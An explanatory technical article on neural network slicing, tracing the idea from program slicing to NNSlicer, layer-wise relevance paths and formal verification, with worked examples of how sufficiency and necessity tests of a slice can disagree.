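# Validating neural network slices, and how slicing compares with other ways of locating the neurons behind a behaviour

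## What a neural network slice is and how one is computed

A neural network slice is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that accounts for a chosen output on chosen inputs. For example, if an image classifier labels a photograph "truck", an engineer can compute a slice for that photograph and output, which identifies part of the network as responsible for the label. The idea comes from software engineering, where researchers have computed slices of ordinary programs since the early 1980s, mainly to help with debugging. In 2020 a group at Peking University and Microsoft Research applied it to neural networks, hoping to explain decisions, shrink models and protect the most valuable part of a model from theft. All of these uses depend on the slice being responsible for the output, but "responsible" has several meanings, and a slice can satisfy one and fail another.

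A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as pixel values. Each neuron in a later layer receives numbers from neurons in the layer before, through connections that papers on slicing often call synapses. Each connection has a weight, which is set during training and then stays fixed. The neuron multiplies each number by the connection's weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation, which varies with the network's input. The nonlinear function is commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and no bias, inputs of 3 and 1 give a total of 5, so its activation is 5. Inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, so its activation is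 0, and the neuron is "dead" on that input. The last layer holds the outputs. In a classifier, it usually has one neuron per category, and the classifier predicts the category whose neuron has the largest value.

### Slicing a program

When programmers trace a wrong value, they ignore unrelated code. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) proposed automating this. The user names a slicing criterion, which for Weiser is a statement and a set of variables, and the slicer returns a smaller program that gives those variables the same values at that statement. Weiser pictured the criterion as a window through which the original program and the slice should look the same.

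His first example is a twelve-line program. It reads X and Y and sets TOTAL and SUM to zero. If X is at most 1, it sets SUM to Y; otherwise it reads Z and sets TOTAL to X times Y. It then prints TOTAL and SUM. The slice for TOTAL at the end of the program keeps the code that reads X and Y, sets TOTAL to zero, branches on X, and multiplies X by Y. It drops everything that concerns SUM and Z. The slice for X at the multiplication contains only the line that reads X and Y.

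A program slice is correct if the slicer produces it by deleting statements from the original program and its behaviour through the window matches the original's whenever the original terminates. Without the termination condition, a slicer would have to determine whether an arbitrary piece of code ever finishes, which no algorithm can do in general. For a similar reason, no algorithm always finds the smallest slice. The whole program is always a correct slice of itself, so a slice is interesting only if it is also much smaller.

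Weiser's method finds slices by working backwards along dependences. If one statement sets Y to X and the next sets Z to Y, then Z depends on X, and a slice for Z must contain both statements. The slice must also include any branch that decides whether one of those statements runs. The method uses only which variables a statement reads and writes, not what the statement computes. It will therefore keep some unnecessary statements, such as one that reads X and writes the same value back, but it won't leave out necessary ones.

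Weiser's slices are static, which means they hold for every possible input. Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, argued that a programmer debugging a failing run wants a narrower, dynamic slice, which preserves behaviour for one particular input. The criterion then consists of the input, an instruction at a given position in the run, and the variables of interest. In one example, they run a fifteen-instruction sorting program on the list 2, 4. The dynamic slice for the second element of the sorted list has two instructions, one that reads the list and one that prints it, because the sort never writes to that element on this run. For the first element, their procedure yields seven instructions, because the sort does write to that element and the write depends on the loop around it. But the write replaces a 2 with a 2, so the two-instruction program would have printed the right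 value here too.

A slicer that deletes code and watches what happens would notice this. Binkley, Gold and colleagues (2014), in *ORBS*, built one. ORBS stands for observation-based slicing, and it works as follows:

1. Run the original program on a set of test inputs and record the values of the chosen variable at the chosen line.
2. Delete a short run of consecutive lines.
3. Try to build what remains. If it does not build, widen the deletion by a line, up to a small maximum.
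4. Run the result on the same inputs. If the recorded values come out identical, make the deletion permanent, and otherwise restore the lines.
5. Go through the program again until a full pass deletes nothing.

The widening in the third step handles lines that can only be deleted together. The opening line of an "if" block can't be deleted without its closing bracket, but once the block's contents are gone, the two lines are adjacent and can be deleted together. ORBS uses no knowledge of the programming language, so it can slice a system written in a mix of Java, C and Python. Because every deletion has passed the comparison, the slices are correct by construction for the test inputs. Binkley and colleagues do not look for the smallest slice overall, since that search is intractable. They stop when the procedure finds nothing more to delete.

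A weakness of observation-based slicing (ORBS) is that the slice can depend on the environment in which the program runs. ORBS will delete the line "a = 0" if the memory that the compiler assigns to "a" already happens to hold a zero. In a word-counting program, the line that initialises one variable stayed in the slice under one C compiler but was deleted under another. To measure this effect, Binkley and Moonen (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing*, sliced 69 C programs under seven combinations of three execution environments. After they removed slices that behaved erratically or lacked the criterion, about a third of the pairwise comparisons gave different slices, though some of the differences were very minor. Deleting part of a neural network raises the same problem more acutely, because the arithmetic needs some number in place of the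 deleted part, and the choice of number can decide whether the behaviour survives.

### Why dependence is not enough in a network

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) extended slicing from programs to networks in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*. They describe their tool, NNSlicer, as the first to slice networks by following the flow of data. As in a program, each value in a network depends on earlier values, so one could in principle trace those dependences back from an output. The difficulty is the number of dependences. Most instructions in an ordinary program don't affect the criterion, whereas almost every neuron in one layer of a network feeds almost every neuron in the next.

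Their toy network has nine neurons (two inputs, hidden layers of three and two, and two outputs) and sixteen synapses. A dependence slice for the first output would leave out the second output and the two synapses that lead into it, and keep the other eight neurons and fourteen synapses, unless a weight were exactly zero. In a classifier with a thousand categories and millions of neurons, the same procedure would remove little besides 999 output neurons and their synapses. The slice would be correct in Weiser's sense but useless. Fixing the input, as a dynamic slice does, helps somewhat because inactive neurons pass on a zero, but many active neurons remain and they all feed the output.

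So a network slicer has to score neurons by how much they matter and drop those below some cutoff. This means network slicing lacks a guarantee that program slicing has, which is that a dependence slice omits only statements that could not have affected the criterion. The neurons omitted from a network slice did affect the criterion, by an amount judged small, and whether many such omissions add up to a large effect has to be tested empirically.

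Activation is the obvious score, but the neurons most active on an image are not always the ones that decide its label. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found that the machine-learning experts they worked with often scored neurons this way and were dissatisfied with the results. In a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog, the second most active neuron had learned to detect dogs' heads, but the most active one had learned to detect balls. It responded strongly to a second, highly recognisable object in the picture, though it was of little use for the label "Shetland sheepdog". Liu and colleagues instead treated the search for critical neurons as a problem of choosing the best subset, which is NP-complete (no efficient exact method is known), and approximated the solution with gradients. The resulting group of neurons and connections, which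 they call a datapath, is essentially a slice, as are the "critical decision paths" of other work from the same years.

NNSlicer relies on the same distinction between responding to an input and contributing to an output. A neuron may respond strongly to cats but contribute nothing to the score for "truck". To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues work backward from the output, layer by layer.

### NNSlicer step by step

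They define a slice of a network M = (N, S), with neurons N and synapses S, relative to a slicing criterion C = (I, O), where I is a set of inputs of interest and O is a set of output neurons of interest. The slice consists of a subset of the neurons and a subset of the synapses that contribute "significantly (above a predetermined threshold)" to the value of any output in O for any input in I.

A neural network slice has the first of Weiser's two properties, since it is still a part of the original. It need not have the second, because the definition does not require the slice, on its own, to behave like the network. The definition instead requires a level of contribution, and the method itself supplies the measure of contribution. Zhang and colleagues use slices to detect manipulated images and to prune and protect models, but a slice that did badly at all three would still satisfy the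 definition.

The computation has three phases. In the profiling phase, NNSlicer runs the whole training set through the network once and records each neuron's average activation. Differential power analysis, an attack on computer chips, inspired this approach. The attacker learns little from a single reading of a chip's power consumption and much more from the differences between readings on different inputs. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across an image, and NNSlicer counts that set as a single neuron. The neuron therefore produces many activations for each image, which NNSlicer first averages into one value. As a result, the slice can show that a neuron mattered but not where in the image it responded.

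The forward phase runs the input of interest through the network and subtracts the averages. If y is a neuron's activation on this input, its relative activation is

Δy = y − (average of y over the training set).

A positive value means that the neuron responds more strongly to this input than to a typical one.

The backward phase starts at the output neurons in the criterion and assigns contribution scores to the neurons before them, then to the neurons before those, until it reaches the input. Consider a neuron n that computes a weighted sum, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and write C for its own contribution score. The local contribution of its i-th input is

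C × Δy × wᵢ × Δxᵢ,

that is, the score of the unit, times the change in the unit, times the weight, times the change in the input. The last two factors together give the amount by which this input has pushed the unit away from its average. Multiplying by Δy makes the result positive if the push went the same way as the unit in the end, and negative if the push went against it. The factor C carries the sign back from the layers above, so that whatever strengthens a neuron that counts against the output also counts against the output. (The pseudocode in the paper sets all scores to zero at the start, which would make every product zero. The output neuron has to begin with some other value, and 1 is the natural one.)

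Here is one unit in numbers. It has three inputs, and its contribution score is 1.

| Input | Weight | Average value | Value now | Change | Weight × change | Local contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 20.4 |
| Second | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 5.1 |
| Third | 0.5 | 4 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.51 |

With average inputs, the unit's value is 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. With the current inputs, it is 6 − 1 + 2.1 = 7.1, so Δy is 5.1, and each local contribution is 5.1 times the entry in the column before it. The second input's contribution is positive even though its weight is negative, because the input is below its average and so lowers the unit's value less than usual.

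The third input supplies 2.1 of the unit's 7.1, more than a quarter, but gets the lowest score because it supplies about as much for every other image. An input exactly at its average would score zero however large its weight. NNSlicer measures what is unusual about an image compared with the training set. This is defensible, but a steady signal that the network relies on for every image will tend to stay out of every slice.

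NNSlicer then uses a threshold, θ, to decide which local contributions to keep. For each unit, it sorts the contributions by size and discards them from the smallest upwards, as long as the influence of everything discarded, relative to the unit's value, stays below θ. For a weighted sum, that influence is the absolute value of the sum of the discarded wᵢΔxᵢ, divided by y. (The printed formula sums over all the inputs, so its result would not depend on which were discarded. Summing over only the discarded ones fits the surrounding text.) With θ at 0.1, the third input can be discarded because its influence is 0.1/7.1, or about 0.014. Discarding the second as well would raise the influence to 1.1/7.1, or about 0.155, so the first and second inputs stay. With θ at 0.2, the second would be discarded too.

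Taken literally, the rule divides by the unit's whole value rather than by the change in it, so a bias can affect which inputs are discarded. With a bias of 50, the unit reacts to this input exactly as before, but its value becomes 57.1. All three inputs together then come to 5.1/57.1, or about 0.09, so the same θ of 0.1 discards all of them. Two large inputs that push in opposite directions can also cancel in the sum and both be discarded. In their slides for the same work, Zhang and colleagues write the rule differently, keeping the fewest top-ranked inputs whose combined weighted value exceeds θ times the total. With the same ranking and a θ of 0.1, that version keeps only the first input of the worked unit, since 6 is well over 0.71. The value of θ alone is therefore not enough to reproduce a slice.

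Each input that survives the threshold adds only the sign of its local contribution, +1 or −1, to the scores of its neuron and synapse. Zhang and colleagues use the sign because different operations produce local contributions on different scales. In the worked unit, the first input, at 20.4, and the second, at 5.1, both receive +1. A neuron's final score is the number of routes along which it contributed positively to the output minus the number along which it contributed negatively. If the first input also feeds a second unit and gets −1 there, its total is 0, so NNSlicer treats it as irrelevant and does not trace back through it, even if its effect in one unit was forty times its effect in the other. The size of a score is also lost between layers. A neuron with a score of 7 passes on the same +1s and −1s as a neuron with a score of 1, because NNSlicer uses only the sign of the score.

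For a criterion with several inputs, NNSlicer computes the scores for each input separately and adds them. The slice consists of all neurons and synapses with nonzero totals, and a user who wants a smaller slice can then discard those with the lowest totals.

Weighted sums make up most of a network, and Zhang and colleagues give similar rules for four other operations: average pooling, maximum pooling, batch normalisation and ReLU. Maximum pooling passes a contribution back only to the input that was the maximum. ReLU passes one back only if its input was positive, which matters for dead neurons. For example, a neuron with an average activation of 3 that is dead on the image in question has a change of −3. That change may matter to the next layer, so the neuron itself can enter the slice. But ReLU passes nothing back, so the neurons that pushed its input below zero receive no contribution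 through that route and may be left out of the slice.

### Cost and reach

NNSlicer took about 4 seconds per image on LeNet (43,000 parameters), 39 seconds on ResNet10 (300,000) and 553 seconds on ResNet18 (11 million), on a server with two graphics cards and two 16-core processors. These times exclude the profiling phase, which runs only once per network. The backward phase took 543 of the 553 seconds on ResNet18. Processing images in batches reduced the time per image to 0.6 seconds on LeNet, 3.4 on ResNet10 and between 40 and 45 on ResNet18 (the paper's figures vary slightly). Ten thousand images on ResNet18 would take about two months one at a time, or around five days in batches. Zhang and colleagues consider that acceptable for companies that already spend weeks training a model. But it is a long time for someone running the control experiments that a slice needs, since each experiment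 may require many slices.

The five operations cover most convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in 2020. Zhang and colleagues did not handle recurrent or graph networks, though they expected that rules for new operations would be easy to add. Their rules also do not cover attention, the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. In attention, the network computes a "query" and a "key" for every token (a word or piece of a word), multiplies queries by keys, and uses the products to set how much each token draws on each of the others.

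Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *IRepair* that slicing by activation does not work for attention at all. In their example, the query of one token is −3 and the key of another is −5. A slicer that treats negative values as inactive would leave out both, but their product is 15, the largest in its row, and the first token attends almost entirely to the second. The argument is sound against methods that judge by the sign or size of an activation alone. It applies less to NNSlicer, whose rule keeps track of signs throughout. A greater obstacle for NNSlicer is probably that its rule needs a fixed weight to multiply by. In attention both factors of the product change with the input, so the rule would need a way to divide the credit between them.

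Imtiaz and colleagues use gradients instead of activations. They take a sample of text that the model should not produce, such as toxic text, and compute how sensitive the model's probability for that text is to each parameter. They then combine these sensitivities into one number for each transformer block (an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it) and retrain only the block with the largest number. They repeat the selection throughout training, so the slice changes with the model. The method needs no threshold because it always selects one block. They applied it to three models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families with 800 million to 1.6 billion parameters.

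This is slicing in a looser sense than Weiser's or Zhang's. A block contains many neurons, and the gradient with respect to its weights measures where a change to the model would most alter the probability of the bad text, which is not necessarily the block most responsible for producing it. Still, *IRepair* appears to be the only work from 2025 or 2026 that describes its method as slicing a transformer, and nobody seems to have published a neuron-by-neuron slicer for transformers comparable to NNSlicer. *WASD* (2026) has a similar aim, since it locates critical neurons in language models that are sufficient conditions for a behaviour, but it is closer to the work on circuits than to program slicing.

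The word "slicing" is also used for techniques that do not locate neurons. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) divides the range of a network's input values so that a logic solver can explain predictions faster. *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) trains a language model to slice ordinary program code.

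### Three claims about a slice

Someone who hands over a slice and calls it responsible for an output may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the slice suffices: the behaviour survives when the slice is kept and the complement is ablated (the activations of everything outside the slice are replaced with values that carry no information about the input). A correct program slice has always had this property, and ORBS checks for it at every deletion. It holds quite well in the worked unit, where returning the third input to its average of 4 and leaving the other two alone changes the unit's value from 7.1 to 7.0.

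They may mean that the slice is necessary, so that ablating it while leaving the complement intact removes the behaviour. This also holds in the worked unit, where setting the first two inputs to their averages lowers the value to 2.1, close to the average of 2. NNSlicer makes its cuts unit by unit, but neither result carries over to a whole network, where the effects of small omissions pass through many layers and the complement may contain other neurons able to do the same job. Program slicing gives limited help with this claim. Even when nothing more can be removed from a program slice, each remaining statement is indispensable only to the slice, and another statement in the full program may be able to take its place.

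Or they may mean that the slice is what the network used to get its answer. This claim differs from the other two combined, as the programs described earlier show. When ORBS deletes "a = 0" because the memory happens to hold a zero, the remaining statements suffice, but they get the zero from a different place than the original program did, so they are not what it used. When the sorting program writes a 2 over a 2, the printed value comes from that write, even though the write was not needed.

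Zhang and colleagues rely on all three claims. They describe a slice as an abstraction of the decision process, which is a claim about what the network used. They say that a sliced network can make predictions without retraining, which is a claim that the slice suffices. Their scheme for protecting a model by hiding its most important weights works only if an attacker cannot do without those weights, so it assumes that the slice is necessary. Keeping only the slice directly tests whether it suffices, and removing only the slice tests whether it is necessary. No single experiment directly tests whether the network used the slice, and this causes most of the difficulty in validating slices.

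## Two tests of a slice: keeping only it, and removing only it

Both tests need a number, m, that measures how strongly a network shows the behaviour. For an image classifier, m could be the value of the "truck" output neuron, known as its logit, or the share of images that keep their original label. For a language model that has read "The parents", it could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". m(S) is the value of m when the experimenter ablates every neuron outside a set S, so m(full) is the value for the untouched network and m(empty) is the value with every neuron ablated.

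In these terms, a slice is sufficient if m(slice) is close to m(full), and necessary if m(complement) is close to m(empty). Two scores put these comparisons on a common scale:

faithfulness = (m(slice) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

completeness = (m(complement) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratios to evaluate sets of neurons in language models. A perfect slice has a faithfulness score of 1 and a completeness score of 0. Lower completeness scores are better because, if the slice is complete, nothing outside it can carry on the behaviour.

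Suppose that m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and that m(full) is 4 and m(empty) is 1, so the network leans slightly towards "are" even with no information about the sentence. If keeping only the slice gives 3.4, the faithfulness score is (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.8. If removing only the slice gives 1.3, the completeness score is (1.3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.1. If we didn't subtract m(empty), a slice that did nothing would have a faithfulness score of 1/4.

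The scores can go above 1 or below 0, so they are not strictly shares. If the complement contains neurons that push towards "is", ablating them could raise m to 4.6 and the faithfulness score to 1.2. Arora and colleagues also average m over a dataset before they divide, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the full network gives 4 on each of two inputs and the slice gives 6 on one and 2 on the other, the slice gets a perfect score despite being wrong on both. Some researchers avoid this by measuring the distance between the full network's output probabilities and the slice's, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). That distance is never negative, so errors on different inputs add up.

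Neither test penalises a slice for including unnecessary neurons. A whole network passes both tests as a slice of itself, just as a whole program is a valid slice of itself, so the scores mean little unless they are reported with the size of the slice. The scores also depend on the value that replaces an ablated activation.

Some of the literature uses a stronger definition of "completeness". *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) calls a circuit complete if it contains every relevant parameter, where a parameter is relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model. Such a circuit is both sufficient and necessary. Checking for completeness means trying every possible ablated version, and even a network of 31 neurons has more than two billion of them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore uses the single removal test, as most other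 work does.

### One test can pass while the other fails

Removing a slice that suffices for a behaviour doesn't necessarily destroy the behaviour. Two toy networks illustrate the difference between the two tests. Each has two neurons, a and b, both with an activation of 1, and ablation sets a neuron to zero. The first network outputs max(a, b) and the second outputs min(a, b). A few ReLU neurons can compute either function, since for positive inputs max(a, b) is a + ReLU(b − a) and min(a, b) is a − ReLU(a − b). The proposed slice is {a}. For comparison, the table also includes a network that outputs a + b.

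| Output | Full network | Keep only a | Remove only a | Faithfulness of {a} | Completeness of {a} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the max network, {a} is sufficient but not necessary, because b alone can produce the same output. In the min network, {a} is necessary but not sufficient, because the output depends on both neurons. Researchers also call the max network an OR gate, the min network an AND gate, and the sum network an ADDER gate.

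The two tests seem as if they should agree because they do when the output is a sum of separate contributions. In that case, the complement supplies whatever the slice does not, so the two scores add up to 1 and either one gives the other. They add up to 2 in the max network and 0 in the min network. A total well above 1 is a sign that the slice and its complement duplicate each other, and a total well below 1 that they depend on each other. A large network may contain both patterns, which can offset each other in the total.

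Depth alone is enough to produce the min pattern, where each neuron is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that one neuron feeds a second, which feeds the output. Ablating either one removes the contribution of both, even if every operation is a plain multiplication. A slice of a deep network that misses one important neuron in one layer can therefore fail the keeping test badly and still pass the removal test.

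*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Its circuits are made of edges (connections between model components), ranked by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. Replacing the activations on the 20 highest-ranked edges left less than a tenth of the behaviour in every model. The circuits that could produce the behaviour on their own were often large and spread out. A reader who saw only the removal test might therefore conclude that 20 edges account for how the models handle animacy, when those edges are only a necessary part.

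Necessity is also easy to show when the slice contains a bottleneck. Ablating the whole first layer of a classifier destroys the "truck" output, but it also destroys every other output, so the layer is necessary for "truck" without being specific to it.

The opposite mistake is to stop after the keeping test. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that a faithful circuit need not be complete, and that many different circuits may be equally faithful, whereas a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. In the max network, for example, {a} and {b} each pass the keeping test, but only {a, b} passes both tests.

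### Critical decision paths

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, ran both tests on image classifiers. Software testers often measure how many of a program's paths their tests exercise, and Xie and colleagues wanted a similar measure for neural networks. They therefore had to identify the neurons that make up the "path" behind each prediction. Their critical decision paths contain only neurons, not the connections between them.

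They find the neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that Bach and colleagues published in 2015. LRP starts with the logit of the predicted class and divides it among the neurons in the layer before. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and continues until it reaches the pixels. If R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and R_i←j is the part of it that passes back to neuron i in the layer before, then

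R_j = sum of R_i←j over all i, and R_i = sum of R_i←j over all j.

As a result, the relevances in each layer sum to the logit. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

LRP has several rules for dividing a neuron's relevance among its inputs, and Xie and colleagues don't name the one they used. The simplest divides it in proportion to each input's activation times its weight. In NNSlicer's worked example, the unit's value of 7.1 was the sum of 6, −1 and 2.1. If the unit's relevance is also 7.1, those three numbers are the relevances of its inputs. NNSlicer ranked the second input above the third, but LRP reverses that order and counts the second as evidence against. They differ because LRP divides up the unit's whole value instead of its change from the average, so a steady signal can enter a critical decision path.

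Later versions of LRP also have a way to divide credit between two activations that are multiplied together, which NNSlicer lacks for transformers. The "half rule" gives each one half of the credit. Arora and colleagues apply it to the multiplications inside feed-forward layers and treat the attention weights as constants.

Xie and colleagues turn relevances into a path by sorting the neurons in each layer by relevance and keeping the highest ones, all of which must be positive, until their total exceeds α times the logit. The parameter α therefore controls the size of the path. Suppose the logit is 10 and a layer has five neurons with relevances of 5, 3, 2.5, 1 and −1.5. With α at 0.7, the first two neurons are enough, since their total of 8 is more than 7. With α at 0.9, the path also needs the third. With α at 1, those three are still enough, because they total 10.5. Their total can exceed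 the logit because another neuron in the layer has negative relevance, so α = 1 does not necessarily mean keeping every neuron.

For each training image, Xie and colleagues compute the path, mask it by setting the activations of all its neurons to zero, and check whether the predicted class changes. They repeat this with the path intact and everything outside it masked. The inconsistency rate is the share of images whose prediction changes. A good path should have a high rate when they mask it and a low rate when they mask the rest. They tried four values of α on each of five networks, and the table gives the results for the value they chose for each network. "Width" is the average percentage of a layer's neurons that are in the path.

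| Network and data | α | Width | Predictions changed by masking the path | Predictions changed by masking the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST digits | 0.8 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| Twelve-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet, SVHN house numbers | 0.7 | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.7 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

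The result for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 looks very strong. Zeroing 82% of the neurons changes one prediction in a thousand, and zeroing the other 18% changes all of them. The ImageNet result is weaker. Xie and colleagues say that masking the neurons outside the path changes very few predictions, between 0% and 3%, but on ImageNet it changed 12.5%, 13.9% and 13.2% at the three smaller values of α. The rate didn't fall as the path grew from 41% to 66% of the neurons. It dropped to 0.2% only at α = 1, when the path contained 98.8% of the network.

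That last slice passes both tests but is useless, because it is nearly the same for every image. Xie and colleagues measured how much the paths for different images overlap. At α = 1, the ImageNet paths of two images from different classes overlapped by 97.9% on average, compared with 99.9% for two images from the same class. At α = 0.7, the figures were 32.2% and 54.9%, so the paths at least distinguished between classes.

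The inconsistency rate does not subtract m(empty), the agreement with the original predictions when every hidden neuron is set to zero. A network in that state gives every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, that label would match the original prediction for about a tenth of the images. Zeroing every hidden neuron should therefore change around 90% of the predictions, but masking the path changed 100%. Subtracting m(empty) would give a completeness score of (0 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about −0.11. With the path masked, the rest of the network seems to work against the original prediction.

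This is probably because a path contains only neurons with positive relevance. Masking the path removes the evidence for the class and leaves the evidence against it. Keeping only the path removes all the evidence against the class, so the sliced network should reach the original prediction more easily than the full network did. Both tests are therefore easier to pass than they seem, at least when they measure whether the label changes.

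On ImageNet, the path holds 41% of the neurons, and zeroing any 41% of this network might break most predictions. Xie and colleagues didn't check this by zeroing random sets of the same size, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does with 100 random sets for each circuit. Masking the neurons outside the path is a partial substitute. It zeroes 59% of the neurons and changes only 12.5% of the predictions, so the network can lose more than half its neurons and keep most of its predictions, depending on which neurons it loses. But the neurons outside the path are far from a random selection, because they include every dead neuron, and zeroing a dead neuron does nothing. A path consists entirely of active neurons, so part of the contrast between the path and the rest comes from comparing active neurons with inactive ones.

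A second experiment in the same work gives better evidence. Xie and colleagues divided the path in each layer into fifths, from the most relevant neurons to the least, and masked one fifth at a time. Each fifth has the same number of neurons, so the number masked is not a confound.

| Network and data | Most relevant fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Least relevant fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
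| Five-layer network, MNIST | 99.1% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 79.7% | 49.0% |
| Twelve-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 7.7% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | 84.1% | 62.4% | 43.2% | 22.6% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 100% | 99.5% | 78.7% | 42.9% | 16.0% |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 73.2% | 27.0% | 15.1% | 9.9% | 6.2% |

The share of changed predictions falls from left to right in every row, so relevance does help identify which active neurons matter. On ImageNet, masking the most relevant fifth of the path, about 8% of the neurons, changes 73% of the predictions, while masking the least relevant fifth changes 6%. Most of the path's 41% of the neurons therefore looks unnecessary, which the removal test on the whole path could not detect. The twelve-layer network shows the max pattern. Masking any one fifth of its path changes at most 9% of the predictions, but masking all five changes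 every prediction, so the fifths must largely be able to substitute for each other.

Xie and colleagues measured the inconsistency rates on training images and used the same rates to choose α, which biases the figures in the first table in the method's favour. The effect is probably small, because there were only four settings and the paper reports all of them. A bigger concern is that the networks were trained on these images, and their predictions on unfamiliar images may be more fragile. The ImageNet classifier gets only 76.8% of its test images right. Xie and colleagues say that the test data showed similar trends, but they give no figures. Arora and colleagues, by comparison, find each set of neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and score it on 40 other pairs.

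Holding data out makes more sense for a slice meant to cover a group of images than for one computed for a single image, which has nothing to generalise to. Xie and colleagues build slices for groups of images by clustering the paths of all the images with the same predicted class and keeping the neurons that appear in more than a given share of each cluster's paths. They mask the same neurons for every image in the cluster.

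For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with seven clusters per class and a cutoff of 90%, the shared path contained 8.7% of the neurons, about half as many as the individual paths. Masking it changed every prediction, and masking the rest changed 4.9%. Shared paths can also fail these tests. With one cluster per class and the same cutoff, the shared paths for AlexNet contained 5.7% of the neurons. Masking them changed only 50.9% of the predictions, while masking the rest changed 37.6%.

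These group tests use only training images that the network already assigns to the class, so a sliced network that output "truck" for every image would pass the keeping test for trucks. Ruling this out would require running the truck slice on cat images and checking that the truck logit falls as it does in the full network.

### Testing on samples and proving over a region

Every result so far comes from running a network on a finite set of inputs. A slice that passes on a photograph of a truck might fail on the same photograph with slightly different lighting. Testing more inputs helps, but no number is enough in general. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified kind of transformer. A set of labelled examples certifies a function if no other function the architecture can compute agrees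 with every example. For some functions, a modest number of examples is enough for one architecture, but adding a single attention head can make the number needed exponential. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that ordinary slices are this hard to check.

The alternative is to prove that the slice suffices for every input in a region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this with tools built to verify that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's output. The region contains every image that differs from one of a few chosen images by at most ε in each pixel. For all of these images, the slice's output, with the complement fixed at zero, is guaranteed to differ from the full network's by at most a tolerance δ.

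To prove it, they join the network to a copy of itself in which the complement is fixed at zero, and feed both the same input. A verifier then checks whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. It first bounds the values each neuron can take over the region. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the problem into cases and repeats the process on each. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

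The search for the slice closely resembles ORBS. Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and go through its components from the last layer to the first, deleting each one if the slice still passes without it. In one version, the verifier must prove the guarantee for the slice to pass, while the second version only checks that the slice is within δ on the three chosen images. The researchers built at least 100 slices per network with each version, then used the verifier to check how many slices from the second version held over the whole region.

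| Network | Components | Average size, tested on three inputs | Share of these that held over the region | Average size, proved | Average time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet, steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

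Most of the slices that passed on the sampled images failed on some nearby input, and adding a few components fixed them. But the sample was only three images, so the comparison overstates the advantage of proofs over sampling. Testing on a few hundred randomly altered copies of each image would probably have caught many of the failures with a small fraction of the computation.

A slice guaranteed to suffice over a larger region of inputs needs more neurons and can end up as almost the whole network. When ε was raised from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST, none of the slices from the sampled version held over the region, and the proved slices contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average.

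The definition of "sufficient" matters at least as much. In the main MNIST experiments, the logit of the correct class had to stay within 2 of its original value, which does not guarantee that the predicted label stays the same. With the same network and images, the slices tested on samples shrank from 12.6 neurons to 5.2 when Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, and grew to 25.6 when they required all ten logits to stay within 4 of their original values.

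They prove a second kind of guarantee, in which the input stays fixed and the activations outside the slice (its complement) may take any values that the network could produce for some input in the region. This guarantee held for 58% of the MNIST slices they found by zero ablation.

Adding neurons to a sufficient slice can make it insufficient. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example in which a network combines six units by exclusive or, so that two equal signals cancel, and outputs x₂. The first unit carries x₂, and the second and third both carry x₁. The first unit is sufficient alone. Adding the second makes the set insufficient, and adding the third makes it sufficient again. A procedure that deletes one unit at a time can get stuck at this set of three, because deleting any one of them makes the set insufficient.

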